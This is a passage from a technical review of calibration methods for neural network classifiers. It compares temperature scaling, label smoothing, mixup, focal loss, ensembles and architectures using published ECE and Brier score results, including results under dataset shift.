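Guo and colleagues compared the methods on 15 combinations of network and image dataset and on four text tasks. The table shows some of the ECEs, in per cent, measured with 15 bins.

| Dataset and network | No correction | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 |
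| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 4.36 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.23 | did not converge |
| Car models, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 1.74 | 4.29 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 |
| Discussion groups (20 News) | 8.02 | 3.60 | 5.52 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 |
| News articles (Reuters) | 0.85 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 |
| Film reviews, two labels | 6.63 | 1.93 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 6.71 | 2.09 | 1.65 | 2.56 | 2.98 | 2.39 |

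They report that temperature scaling "outperforms all other methods on the vision tasks", which is slightly too strong. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE in 10 of the 15 image tests and came close in the others. It never had the lowest ECE on the text tasks, where isotonic regression was best twice, and histogram binning and vector scaling once each.

The differences on text are small, however, and so were the test sets. The five-label review task had 2,210 test examples. If these were spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated classifier an ECE of about 2%. The corrected ECEs on this task range from 1.65% to 2.98%, so they are weak evidence that any one method is best.

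Other measures favour temperature scaling more clearly. Histogram binning lowered the ECE of the ImageNet ResNet but raised its NLL from 0.90 to 1.45, while temperature scaling lowered the NLL to 0.87. ECE compares the recalibrated model's confidence with that same model's accuracy, so it does not penalise the loss of accuracy caused by binning.

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling overfit because it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images. It increased the network's ECE and raised its error rate from 27.8% to 38.8%. On CIFAR-10, where it needs only 110 parameters, it reduced the ECE of the same type of network from 4.6% to 1.0%. According to Mattei and Loureiro, later researchers made matrix scaling competitive with temperature scaling by adding penalties meant to prevent this overfitting.

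Guo and colleagues found that vector scaling, though more flexible than temperature scaling, gave almost the same solution on their networks, with nearly equal multipliers for all classes. They concluded that "network miscalibration is intrinsically low dimensional". This need not hold for other networks. A two-class model might have a logit gap of 1 on half of its cases and 3 on the rest, giving confidences of 0.73 and 0.95. If it is right 80% and 85% of the time, the first group needs a T of 0.72 and the second a T of 1.73, so no single T corrects both. Mattei and Loureiro note that the best correction is usually not linear in the logits even in very simple problems, and they regard it as an open question why temperature scaling works so well.

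### What a single temperature leaves unchanged

Dividing all of an input's logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest, so temperature scaling doesn't affect accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro proved that no other linear correction guarantees unchanged predictions. If Wz + b always has its largest entry in the same place as the logit vector z, it must equal βz plus a number that is the same for every class. Adding that number doesn't change the softmax output, so only β affects the probabilities. A more flexible correction must be nonlinear or risk changing some predictions.

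With three or more classes, however, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs receives the higher confidence.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9, −10) | 0.525 | 0.494 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.391 |

At T = 1, confidence is lower for the first input because two of its classes are almost tied. At T = 4, it is higher for the first input because the third class is still very unlikely, while the second input's probability has spread over all three classes. Calibration temperatures are usually between 1 and 2.5, far below ODIN's, so they change the ranking of inputs less.

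For any single input, a higher T spreads a classifier's probabilities more evenly. Mattei and Loureiro show that it can have the opposite effect on whole texts from language models, which write in small pieces called tokens and apply T to each choice of token separately. In their toy model, the first token is A with probability 0.51 and B otherwise. The second is almost a coin toss after A and almost certain after B. Lowering T makes A more likely, so the second token is more often hard to predict. Over some range of temperatures, a lower T therefore makes the whole text more varied.

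### Does calibration make errors harder to detect?

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that better calibrated confidence often doesn't make a network's mistakes easier to find. Temperature scaling made error detection slightly worse when they fitted T on held-out data. Even when they chose T on the test data itself, the improvement was negligible. One would expect this, because temperature scaling hardly changes how predictions rank by confidence.

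Some methods that calibrate a network during training made its errors harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. ECE fell from 4.14% to 2.97%, but the AUROC for detecting errors also fell, from 90.8 to 86.9. Label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly less certain labels, reduced the AUROC to 81.9. Both methods lowered confidence in correct answers so much that it overlapped more with confidence in mistakes.

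Better calibration did not always worsen error detection. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well, lowered the same network's ECE to 1.60%, a larger reduction than mixup's, and left the AUROC at 90.7. Zhu and colleagues also developed a training method that looks for solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect. It improved both calibration and error detection.

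The AUROC also exaggerates the harm from mixup, because mixup changes which mistakes there are to detect. Jaeger and colleagues prefer to measure the average error rate among accepted answers. On CIFAR-100, mixup did better than ordinary training by this measure for three of the four networks that Zhu and colleagues tested, and for one of them it lowered the rate from 7.7% to 7.1%. On CIFAR-10, mixup did worse for all four networks.

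Later papers disagree about how general the problem is. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that calibration methods often harm error detection on ImageNet as well, as do scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as ODIN, energy and the maximum logit. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) argues that a suitable calibration technique can help on some tasks.

The strongest claim comes from Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), who state in *Revisiting Confidence Calibration for Misclassification Detection in VLMs* that standard calibration "inherently impairs" the detection of errors. VLMs are vision-language models such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. Huang and colleagues offer a proof that starts with a perfectly calibrated model. In such a model, the share of answers above a confidence cutoff that are correct equals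 the average confidence of those answers, which is normally below 1. They then prove that a model whose accuracy rises more steeply than its confidence does better at the same cutoff.

The proof compares two different models that produce the same confidences, rather than one model before and after calibration. For example, a model with many classes might give half of its answers a confidence of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, and be right on 90% of the first half and 10% of the second. A calibrated model with the same confidences would be right 70% and 30% of the time. Both models have an accuracy of 50%, but the first detects errors better, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.70. The first model can also be perfectly calibrated by changing 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.1. This keeps its answers in the same order, so its AUROC stays at 0.90.

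The experiments don't establish an inherent conflict either. Huang and colleagues tested CLIP on six image datasets. A calibration method called FeatureClipping raised the AUROC on four and lowered it on two, increasing the average from 77.9 to 78.5. Another method, DOR, lowered the AUROC on all six by 0.2 to 1.6 points, but it also retrains part of the model's input, which changes the classifier itself. None of the comparisons includes ordinary temperature scaling.

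Their own method uses a small network to choose a separate temperature for each image, based on the logits and on CLIP's internal representations of the image and the predicted label. Trained on 16 labelled images per class, it raised the average AUROC to 83.5. The gain comes from extra information about which images CLIP tends to get wrong, which a single temperature can't use. The method also improved both the AUROC and the Brier score on two shifted versions of ImageNet. On the harder one, the AUROC rose from 65.7 to 68.2 and the Brier score fell from 0.814 to 0.796.

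## Which changes to training improve calibration, and do they hold when the data shift?

Temperature scaling corrects a network's probabilities after training, while other methods change the training itself or average the predictions of several networks. These methods can make an overconfident network better calibrated by lowering its confidence or raising its accuracy, and they differ in how much they change each. Most reduce calibration error on ordinary test images. On shifted inputs, the best results so far have come from averaging several networks and from starting with a network pretrained on a large dataset.

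### Softer labels

Ordinary labels give the true class a target probability of 1, which a softmax can approach only if the logits keep growing. Label smoothing lowers the target by taking a small amount ε from the true class and spreading it evenly over all K classes:

target for the true class = 1 − ε + ε/K

target for every other class = ε/K

With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. A network meets them exactly when the true class's logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5. A larger gap would raise the training loss.

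*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that label smoothing with ε = 0.05 reduced the ECE of a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 2.4%. Temperature scaling the same network, trained without label smoothing, gave 2.1%. On ImageNet, label smoothing cut another network's ECE from 7.1% to 3.5%, while temperature scaling cut it to 2.2%. The two methods were about equal for a network that translates English into German, with an ECE of 1.9% for label smoothing and 1.8% for temperature scaling. Label smoothing improved the translations but worsened the NLL, whatever temperature the researchers applied afterwards.

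The smoothed target is the same for every example and does not depend on how accurate the network will be, so it can be too low. For example, if a ten-class network trained with ε = 0.1 gives every prediction a confidence of 0.91 and is right 97% of the time, it is underconfident by 6 percentage points. A network trained without smoothing that had the same accuracy and an average confidence of 0.99 would be overconfident by only 2 points.

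Real networks show the same problem. In *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with label smoothing (ε = 0.1) was 95.5% accurate but had an ECE of 8.9%, against 2.3% with ordinary training. ECE measures the size of the error in confidence but not its direction. The temperatures in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) show the direction, because a best temperature below 1 means that confidence was too low. On Tiny ImageNet, label smoothing hardly changed a ResNet-50's ECE (15.2% with it, 15.3% without), but the best temperature fell from 1.4 to 0.7, so label smoothing had replaced overconfidence with a similar amount of underconfidence.

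Mixup softens labels by blending pairs of training images:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two images and yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels. With λ = 0.7, a blend of a cat photograph and a dog photograph has targets of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Training draws a new λ for each pair, and a setting called α controls how often the two images get similar weights.

Thulasidasan and colleagues found that moderate mixing lowered a ResNet-18's ECE from 2.3% to 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.9% to 3.5% on CIFAR-100, and raised accuracy by about one percentage point. With α = 1, which makes every λ equally likely, the ECE rose to 10.0% and 9.1% respectively, which they attribute to underconfidence.

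They also tested whether the improvement came from blending the images or blending the labels. When they blended the images but gave each blend only the label of the image with more weight, calibration no longer improved. Extra variety in the images was not enough, and the softer labels seem to matter most.

### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues studied why a network's test NLL rises late in training. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the rise came entirely from misclassified images, as the network became increasingly confident in its mistakes. The NLL on correctly classified images kept falling.

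Their remedy was focal loss, which other researchers had introduced for detecting objects in images. If p is the probability that the network gives the true class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · ln p

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary NLL. A larger γ reduces the weight of examples that the network already labels confidently. The size of the resulting update to the last layer, relative to ordinary training, is

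(1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ − 1) · ln p

For γ = 3, an example with p = 0.9 produces an update 0.4% as large as usual, while one with p = 0.2 produces an update 13% larger than usual. Training therefore does little to enlarge the logits further once the network labels an example correctly and with fair confidence. Mukhoti and colleagues used γ = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and γ = 3 for the rest. A ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 fell from 17.5% to 4.5%, while its error rate stayed at about 23%.

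Focal loss has a weakness when the right answer is uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that it is not a proper score in general. If an event has a probability of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 minimizes the expected NLL, but a forecast of about 0.56 minimizes the expected focal loss with γ = 3. This may be why focal loss raised the ECE from 7.4% to 9.2% for a network that classified the sentiment of film reviews. The best temperature for that network was 0.7, so it was underconfident.

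### Augmentation and pretraining

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images, which can make it more accurate on inputs that differ from the originals. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) is a version designed to improve calibration as well. It makes three copies of each image and alters each one with a short chain of random changes, such as rotating it or reducing the number of colour levels. It then averages the three copies with random weights and blends the average with the original image.

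AugMix produces two such copies for every image and adds a penalty to the loss when the network's predictions for the three versions differ:

loss = NLL on the original + λ · JS(p_original; p_copy 1; p_copy 2)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It averages how far each of the three sets of probabilities is from their mean, and it is zero if all three are identical. λ sets the weight of the penalty.

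The researchers tested AugMix on versions of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur, artificial weather and other corruptions, and excluded any overlapping image changes from training. The average error rate on corrupted images across four network designs fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. They also report a lower root-mean-square calibration error on clean and corrupted images. Better accuracy can explain much of such an improvement in calibration. For example, a network whose average confidence stayed at 0.90 would be overconfident by 19 percentage points at the original error rate and by 2.5 at the new one.

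Engineers can pretrain a network on a large dataset, then fine-tune it on the smaller dataset for the task. Hendrycks and colleagues credit a 2019 paper by Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika with showing that pretraining can improve calibration. This may be because a pretrained network already recognises useful features and can learn the new task without fitting every detail of a small training set. Much larger comparisons of pretrained networks have since supported the finding.

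### Averaging several predictions

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. All the units are normally active when the network is in use, but dropout at test time, often called Monte Carlo dropout, keeps switching off random units, runs each input through the network many times and averages the probabilities.

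A deep ensemble instead averages the predictions of separate networks. The networks are trained on the same data but start from different random weights, so they make somewhat different mistakes. Suppose five networks classify a photograph as a cat or a dog, each with a confidence of 0.95. If all five predict dog, the ensemble's confidence is 0.95. If four predict dog and one predicts cat, it is (4 × 0.95 + 0.05)/5, or 0.77. The networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar or corrupted images, so the ensemble becomes less confident on them, even if each network remains very confident.

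### Why the improvements do not simply add up

An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. If pₘₖ is the probability that network m gives class k, then for M networks

maxₖ (1/M) Σₘ pₘₖ ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxₖ pₘₖ

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the members' average confidence. They are equal only if all members share a top class.

An ensemble's lower confidence helps when its members are overconfident, but it can harm calibration when they are not. Suppose three networks are each right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%. Their ensemble might be right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, which makes it underconfident by 6 points. Label smoothing and mixup also lower confidence, so an ensemble of networks trained with them can be even more underconfident. Wen and colleagues reported in 2021 that combining ensembles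 with data augmentation can worsen calibration.

Label smoothing also combines poorly with temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues measured ECE before and after temperature scaling for eleven combinations of dataset and network. The table shows the results for five of them, in per cent, with an arrow from the value before scaling to the value after.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
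|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.5 → 3.4 | 7.8 → 4.0 | 4.5 → 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 21.0 → 4.3 | 12.9 → 7.5 | 3.7 → 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.2 → 0.9 | 4.3 → 1.8 | 1.6 → 0.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.3 → 5.5 | 15.2 → 6.5 | 1.8 → 1.8 |
| Film reviews, Tree-LSTM | 7.4 → 2.6 | 4.8 → 4.1 | 9.2 → 1.8 |

Label smoothing had a lower ECE than ordinary training in ten of the eleven combinations before temperature scaling, but a higher ECE in all eleven afterwards. Focal loss worked much better with temperature scaling. After scaling, it had a lower ECE than ordinary training in all eleven combinations, though sometimes by only 0.02 percentage points.

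Müller and colleagues' study of a network's internal features suggests why label smoothing and temperature scaling combine poorly. Label smoothing gathers the training examples of each class into a tight cluster at equal distances from the other classes. The network then loses much of the information about how closely each poodle resembles other breeds. Temperature scaling can stretch or shrink the differences between logits, but it can't restore differences that training has removed. Müller and colleagues found that this loss made the network a worse teacher for other networks, but they did not think it harmed calibration.

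Wang, Feng and Zhang warned in 2021 that training methods meant to improve calibration can make post-hoc corrections, which are applied after training, less effective. Because of this warning, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues tested the two together in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025).

### What happens as the inputs change

All these corrections are easiest when the test images resemble the training images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of methods when the two differ. They tested an ordinary network, temperature scaling, dropout at test time, ensembles of ten networks and stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over samples from those ranges. Two other methods reduced computation by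 applying dropout or variational inference only to the network's last layer.

For images, the researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and applied 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of intensity. For advertising, they used 37 million records from the company Criteo to predict whether a person would click on an advert. They simulated shift by replacing a growing share of each record's 26 categorical entries with random values. They fitted the temperatures only on clean data.

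The table gives ECE in per cent over all the shifted versions of each dataset. The median is before the slash and the upper quartile is after it.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |
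| Variational inference | 6.4 / 18.7 | not tested | 25.4 / 25.4 |
| Dropout, last layer | 13.6 / 29.2 | 7.1 / 12.3 | 10.0 / 13.6 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 13.5 / 27.5 | 10.6 / 14.8 | 12.7 / 16.2 |

Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted images, but much less than on clean ones, and ensembles had a clear advantage on the more difficult corruptions. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction, and the median Brier score was also worse (0.391 with temperature scaling, 0.385 without).

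Ovadia and colleagues conclude that ensembles perform best on most measures. Their figures support this for images, but less clearly for advertising data. There, ensembles had the best median Brier score (0.366), but dropout had the lowest ECE, and it also had a better Brier score than ensembles when more than 60% of the entries were random. They also write that dropout consistently outperformed temperature scaling, but on ImageNet dropout had a lower ECE and a worse median Brier score (0.754 against 0.726).

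An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network. To test whether its advantage came from size alone, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the single networks for CIFAR-10. This made the networks no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and heavy corruption. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from the first five members, although adding more, up to 50, still helped slightly. An ensemble needs the training time, storage and computation of all its members, while dropout needs repeated computation but only one stored network.

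For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a network on ten of the 20 internet discussion groups and tested it on the other ten. They call the texts from the unused groups "shifted" data, but these texts are out-of-distribution in the narrower sense, because they belong to none of the network's classes. Only ensembles were consistently less certain about these texts than about familiar ones. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase the network's uncertainty about them.

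The researchers also trained networks to identify ten types of bacteria from their DNA and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar types. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

The methods ranked differently on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but had the best Brier score by far on heavily rotated or displaced ones. It was hard to train on larger problems, and did worse than every other method on the advertising data. A method's success on digits is therefore poor evidence that it will work elsewhere.

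### Can one choose a temperature for unknown shifts?

A temperature fitted on clean images corrects a network's overconfidence on those images, but shift usually makes the network more overconfident. Suppose a two-class network always has a gap of 4 between its logits on clean images and is right 92% of the time. The best temperature is 1.64, which lowers its confidence from 0.98 to 0.92. On blurred images, the gap falls to 3 and accuracy to 65%. The same temperature gives a confidence of 0.86, which is 21 percentage points too high, compared with 30 without any correction. Matching confidence to accuracy on the blurred images would take a temperature of 4.85.

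One remedy is to predict a suitable temperature for each kind of data. Yu and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2022, called multi-domain temperature scaling. It uses held-out data from several domains, such as hospitals, to learn how the best temperature varies between them. Roschewitz and colleagues consider it highly impractical, because the available domains must also represent the shifts that will occur later. This objection seems fair for a developer with data from a single hospital, but less so for one that already has dozens of hospitals as customers.

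A simpler method adds a few outliers to the held-out set before fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures unrelated to any of their tasks, adding about one for every ten familiar images. They gave every class the same target probability for these photographs.

In the two-class example, adding outliers with a logit gap of 3 and targets of 0.5 raises the best temperature from 1.64 to 1.87. Confidence on the blurred images then falls from 0.86 to 0.83, which reduces the network's overconfidence from 21 points to 18. But its confidence on clean images falls to 0.90, although it is right 92% of the time. Because the outliers contain no information about blur, they only make the correction stronger, which improves calibration on shifted images but worsens it somewhat on clean ones.

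### A test on 420 classifiers

Roschewitz and colleagues tested these ideas on eight image tasks with real shifts rather than artificial corruptions. Four tasks were medical: mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays and retinal photographs from different places and equipment, and tissue slides with different staining. The other four included new subtypes of animals and drawings in place of photographs.

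For each task, they trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad collections of data), plus a fifth for the medical tasks. They trained each network with five losses, for a total of 420 classifiers: ordinary NLL, label smoothing, focal loss, entropy regularisation (which penalises very concentrated probabilities), and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation.

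Among networks trained from scratch and left uncorrected, the combined loss had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither part of the loss did as well consistently on its own.

Post-hoc correction removed this advantage. No training loss then consistently beat ordinary NLL, so Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that developers who plan to correct the probabilities afterwards don't need a special loss. This partly conflicts with earlier results in which focal loss kept a lead after temperature scaling. Those results came from ordinary test data and mostly from small images, so both findings can be right.

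Adding outliers to the held-out set gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, whichever loss the researchers used. The choice of post-hoc method mattered much less. Temperature scaling with outliers did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for shifted data, which sets a separate temperature for each image. On five tasks, however, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on ordinary data.

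The result may be slightly optimistic. Roschewitz and colleagues chose the proportion of outliers after comparing the effects of different values on both ordinary and shifted data, and a developer won't have the shifted data in advance. But they used the same proportion for every task, which limits how much they could have gained from the choice.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever post-hoc method was used. The advantage was especially large on the Brier score, partly because the fine-tuned models were also more accurate. A separate comparison of model sizes indicated that the improvement came from pretraining rather than from their larger size. Temperature scaling with outliers still improved the calibration of the fine-tuned models considerably.

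Ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models were the best calibrated. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one to the finished ensemble usually gave better calibration on ordinary data. This is expected, because averaging lowers the confidence of members that are already calibrated. The resulting ensemble is underconfident on ordinary images, but that offsets some of the overconfidence that shift causes.

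Adding outliers helped single networks but often harmed ensembles. On the retinal, mammogram and tissue tasks, it made ensembles less well calibrated under shift, and the decline was even larger on ordinary data. Averaging the members' predictions reduces confidence, as does the higher temperature that results from adding outliers, and together they can reduce it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend adding outliers for a single network, but ordinary temperature scaling of each member for an ensemble.

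### Learning accuracy and calibration together

Post-hoc correction needs held-out data and a separate fitting step. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, try to avoid both. Their method, COG, trains the network and its correction at the same time, on the same training images and with the same loss. The only difference is the size of the steps:

θ_network ← θ_network − λ_f · gradient of the loss

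θ_correction ← θ_correction − λ_c · gradient of the loss, with λ_c < λ_f

Here θ stands for the weights being learned, and λ_f and λ_c are the step sizes. The correction can be a temperature or a matrix, as in post-hoc methods. In the simplest version, COG-FC, the correction is the network's existing last layer, so the only change from ordinary training is that the last layer learns more slowly.

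Kalampalikis and colleagues justify this with a game in which a leader (the correction) changes slowly and a follower (the network) adapts to it. That doesn't fully explain why the method should correct overconfidence, because the correction and the network minimise the same loss on the same training images. A simpler explanation may be that a slow-learning last layer limits the growth of the logits.

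The table compares COG-FC with ordinary training, temperature scaling and label smoothing, using ResNet-101 networks trained from scratch. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the Brier score.

| Test images | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | COG-FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 / 0.17 | 90.5 / 0.15 | 90.1 / 0.16 | 89.9 / 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.0 / 0.60 | 65.0 / 0.53 | 65.8 / 0.48 | 70.5 / 0.41 |
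| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 74.3 / 0.45 | 74.3 / 0.41 | 74.2 / 0.42 | 68.8 / 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 45.9 / 0.92 | 45.9 / 0.81 | 47.1 / 0.71 | 44.1 / 0.77 |

COG-FC did much better than the other methods on clean CIFAR-100 images, but part of its lower Brier score comes from higher accuracy. The comparison may also overstate its advantage, because the ordinarily trained network was only 65% accurate, while Mukhoti and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNets were about 77% accurate on the same test images. A method that restrains overfitting has more room to improve on a network this weak.

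The improvement did not carry over reliably to corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, COG-FC lost more than five percentage points of accuracy and had a worse Brier score than the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, it beat ordinary training and temperature scaling on the Brier score but not label smoothing. Kalampalikis and colleagues leave improving performance under shift to future work. They did not include ensembles in the main comparison, so it remains unclear whether training this way could replace ensembles, which are the most reliable of the older methods but require the most computation.

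## Are newer and larger image classifiers better calibrated?

Guo and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "modern neural networks, unlike those from a decade ago, are poorly calibrated", and that larger networks tended to be worse. If that trend had continued, gains in accuracy would have come with less trustworthy probabilities. In 2021 Minderer and colleagues tested whether it had by comparing existing classifiers. Such a comparison can reveal a trend, but it makes the cause hard to establish.

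### A comparison of 180 classifiers

The comparison covers 180 models from 16 families. Members of a family share a design and a general training method but differ in size or amount of training. These are the main ones:

| Family | Type of network | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional, from 2012 | ImageNet |
| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Up to 300 million labelled images |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Images without labels |
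| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Billions of social media hashtags |
| ViT | Transformer | Large labelled collections |
| MLP-Mixer | Neither | Large labelled collections |
| CLIP | Convolutional or transformer | Images with captions |

A convolutional network passes small filters over an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with simpler layers.

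All the models except CLIP had their final training on ImageNet. Minderer and colleagues fitted a temperature for each model on 20% of ImageNet's validation set, or 10,000 photographs. They computed ECE on the other 40,000, using 100 equal-mass bins.

MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ImageNet networks of 2017. The most recent designs were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, so their advantage didn't come only from a better average level of confidence. At a given accuracy, ViT and MLP-Mixer had a lower ECE than BiT, and BiT had a lower ECE than SimCLR or ResNeXt-WSL.

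Within most families, the larger models had slightly higher calibration error, consistent with the 2017 claim, but they were also much more accurate. In one pair of ViTs, the larger model had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller model.

The effect of size reversed on shifted images. Minderer and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the corruption grew, but calibration worsened more slowly in larger models, and more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families. Results were similar on newly collected photographs (ImageNetV2), on cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R), and on photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them (ImageNet-A). If no other model beat a given model on both accuracy and calibration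 on ordinary ImageNet, none did on the shifted sets either.

In an earlier study, Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of calibrating a given network and found that good calibration on clean data often failed to predict good calibration under distribution shift. This is compatible with the finding of Minderer and colleagues, because they compared different networks.

On shifted data, more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues point out that some of this correlation is expected, because random noise in a model's outputs would worsen both accuracy and calibration.

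### Is the architecture responsible?

Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably "a major determinant" of calibration. They reached this view mainly by ruling out two alternatives.

Enlarging a BiT network makes it more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. No size of BiT matches vision transformers' combination of accuracy and calibration.

The other was the amount of pretraining. They compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. They call this a 300-fold range, although it is nearer 230. After temperature scaling, the ECEs in per cent were as follows.

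| Network | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| BiT-R101x3 (larger) | 2.72 | 3.11 | 2.36 |

More data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on ECE. With 100 bins, even a perfectly calibrated network of this accuracy would have an ECE of roughly 1% by chance, so these results are stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. In a separate experiment, Minderer and colleagues varied the length of pretraining on the same dataset. Longer pretraining cut the larger network's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%.

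These results show that size and pretraining data don't explain the differences between families, but they don't establish that architecture does. The families also differ in their training objectives, image augmentation and regularisation (techniques that limit overfitting). SimCLR and BiT are both ResNets but differ in calibration at the same accuracy, which suggests that training matters. A convincing test of architecture would compare a convolutional network and a transformer trained in the same way.

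ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, uses many design choices and training techniques from transformers, which made a fairer comparison between the two possible. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compares ConvNeXt with older convolutional networks and with two kinds of transformer, ViT and Swin. The table gives some of the paper's results without temperature scaling, in per cent.

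| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | ECE, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet-R | ECE, ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 74.0 | 3.5 | 15.5 | 42.9 |
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 78.2 | 9.4 | 15.3 | 29.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 85.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 78.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 84.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 12.0 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 84.7 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 8.8 |

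The ViTs had the lowest ECE on ordinary photographs, but Swin-B, also a transformer, had one of the highest. On the two shifted sets, ConvNeXt-B was better calibrated than either ViT. Pinto and colleagues found that neither transformers nor convolutional networks were clearly better calibrated, and the table supports that finding.

They also found that the way images are prepared for a network can matter as much as its design. With a different preparation, BiT-R50x1's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.0% to 80.1% and its ECE fell from 3.5% to 1.6%. The older convolutional networks are therefore at some disadvantage in the table.

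Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, matched the models more closely. Their ConvNeXt and ViT had the same accuracy (85.5%), nearly the same number of parameters and the same pretraining dataset. ConvNeXt was better calibrated on ImageNet and had the lower ECE in most comparisons at other sizes. Vishniakov and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Minderer and colleagues to the older convolutional networks in the 2021 comparison. They used public models, so they could not make the training methods identical either.

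*All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) compared a ViT with a ResNet on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at different levels of brightness, using a calibration measure that needs no bins. The transformer again did better, with lower calibration error at every brightness level. But a ResNet is an older design, so this result can't separate the effect of convolution from that of newer training methods. The ConvNeXt results make convolution an unlikely cause.

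### Accuracy or calibration?

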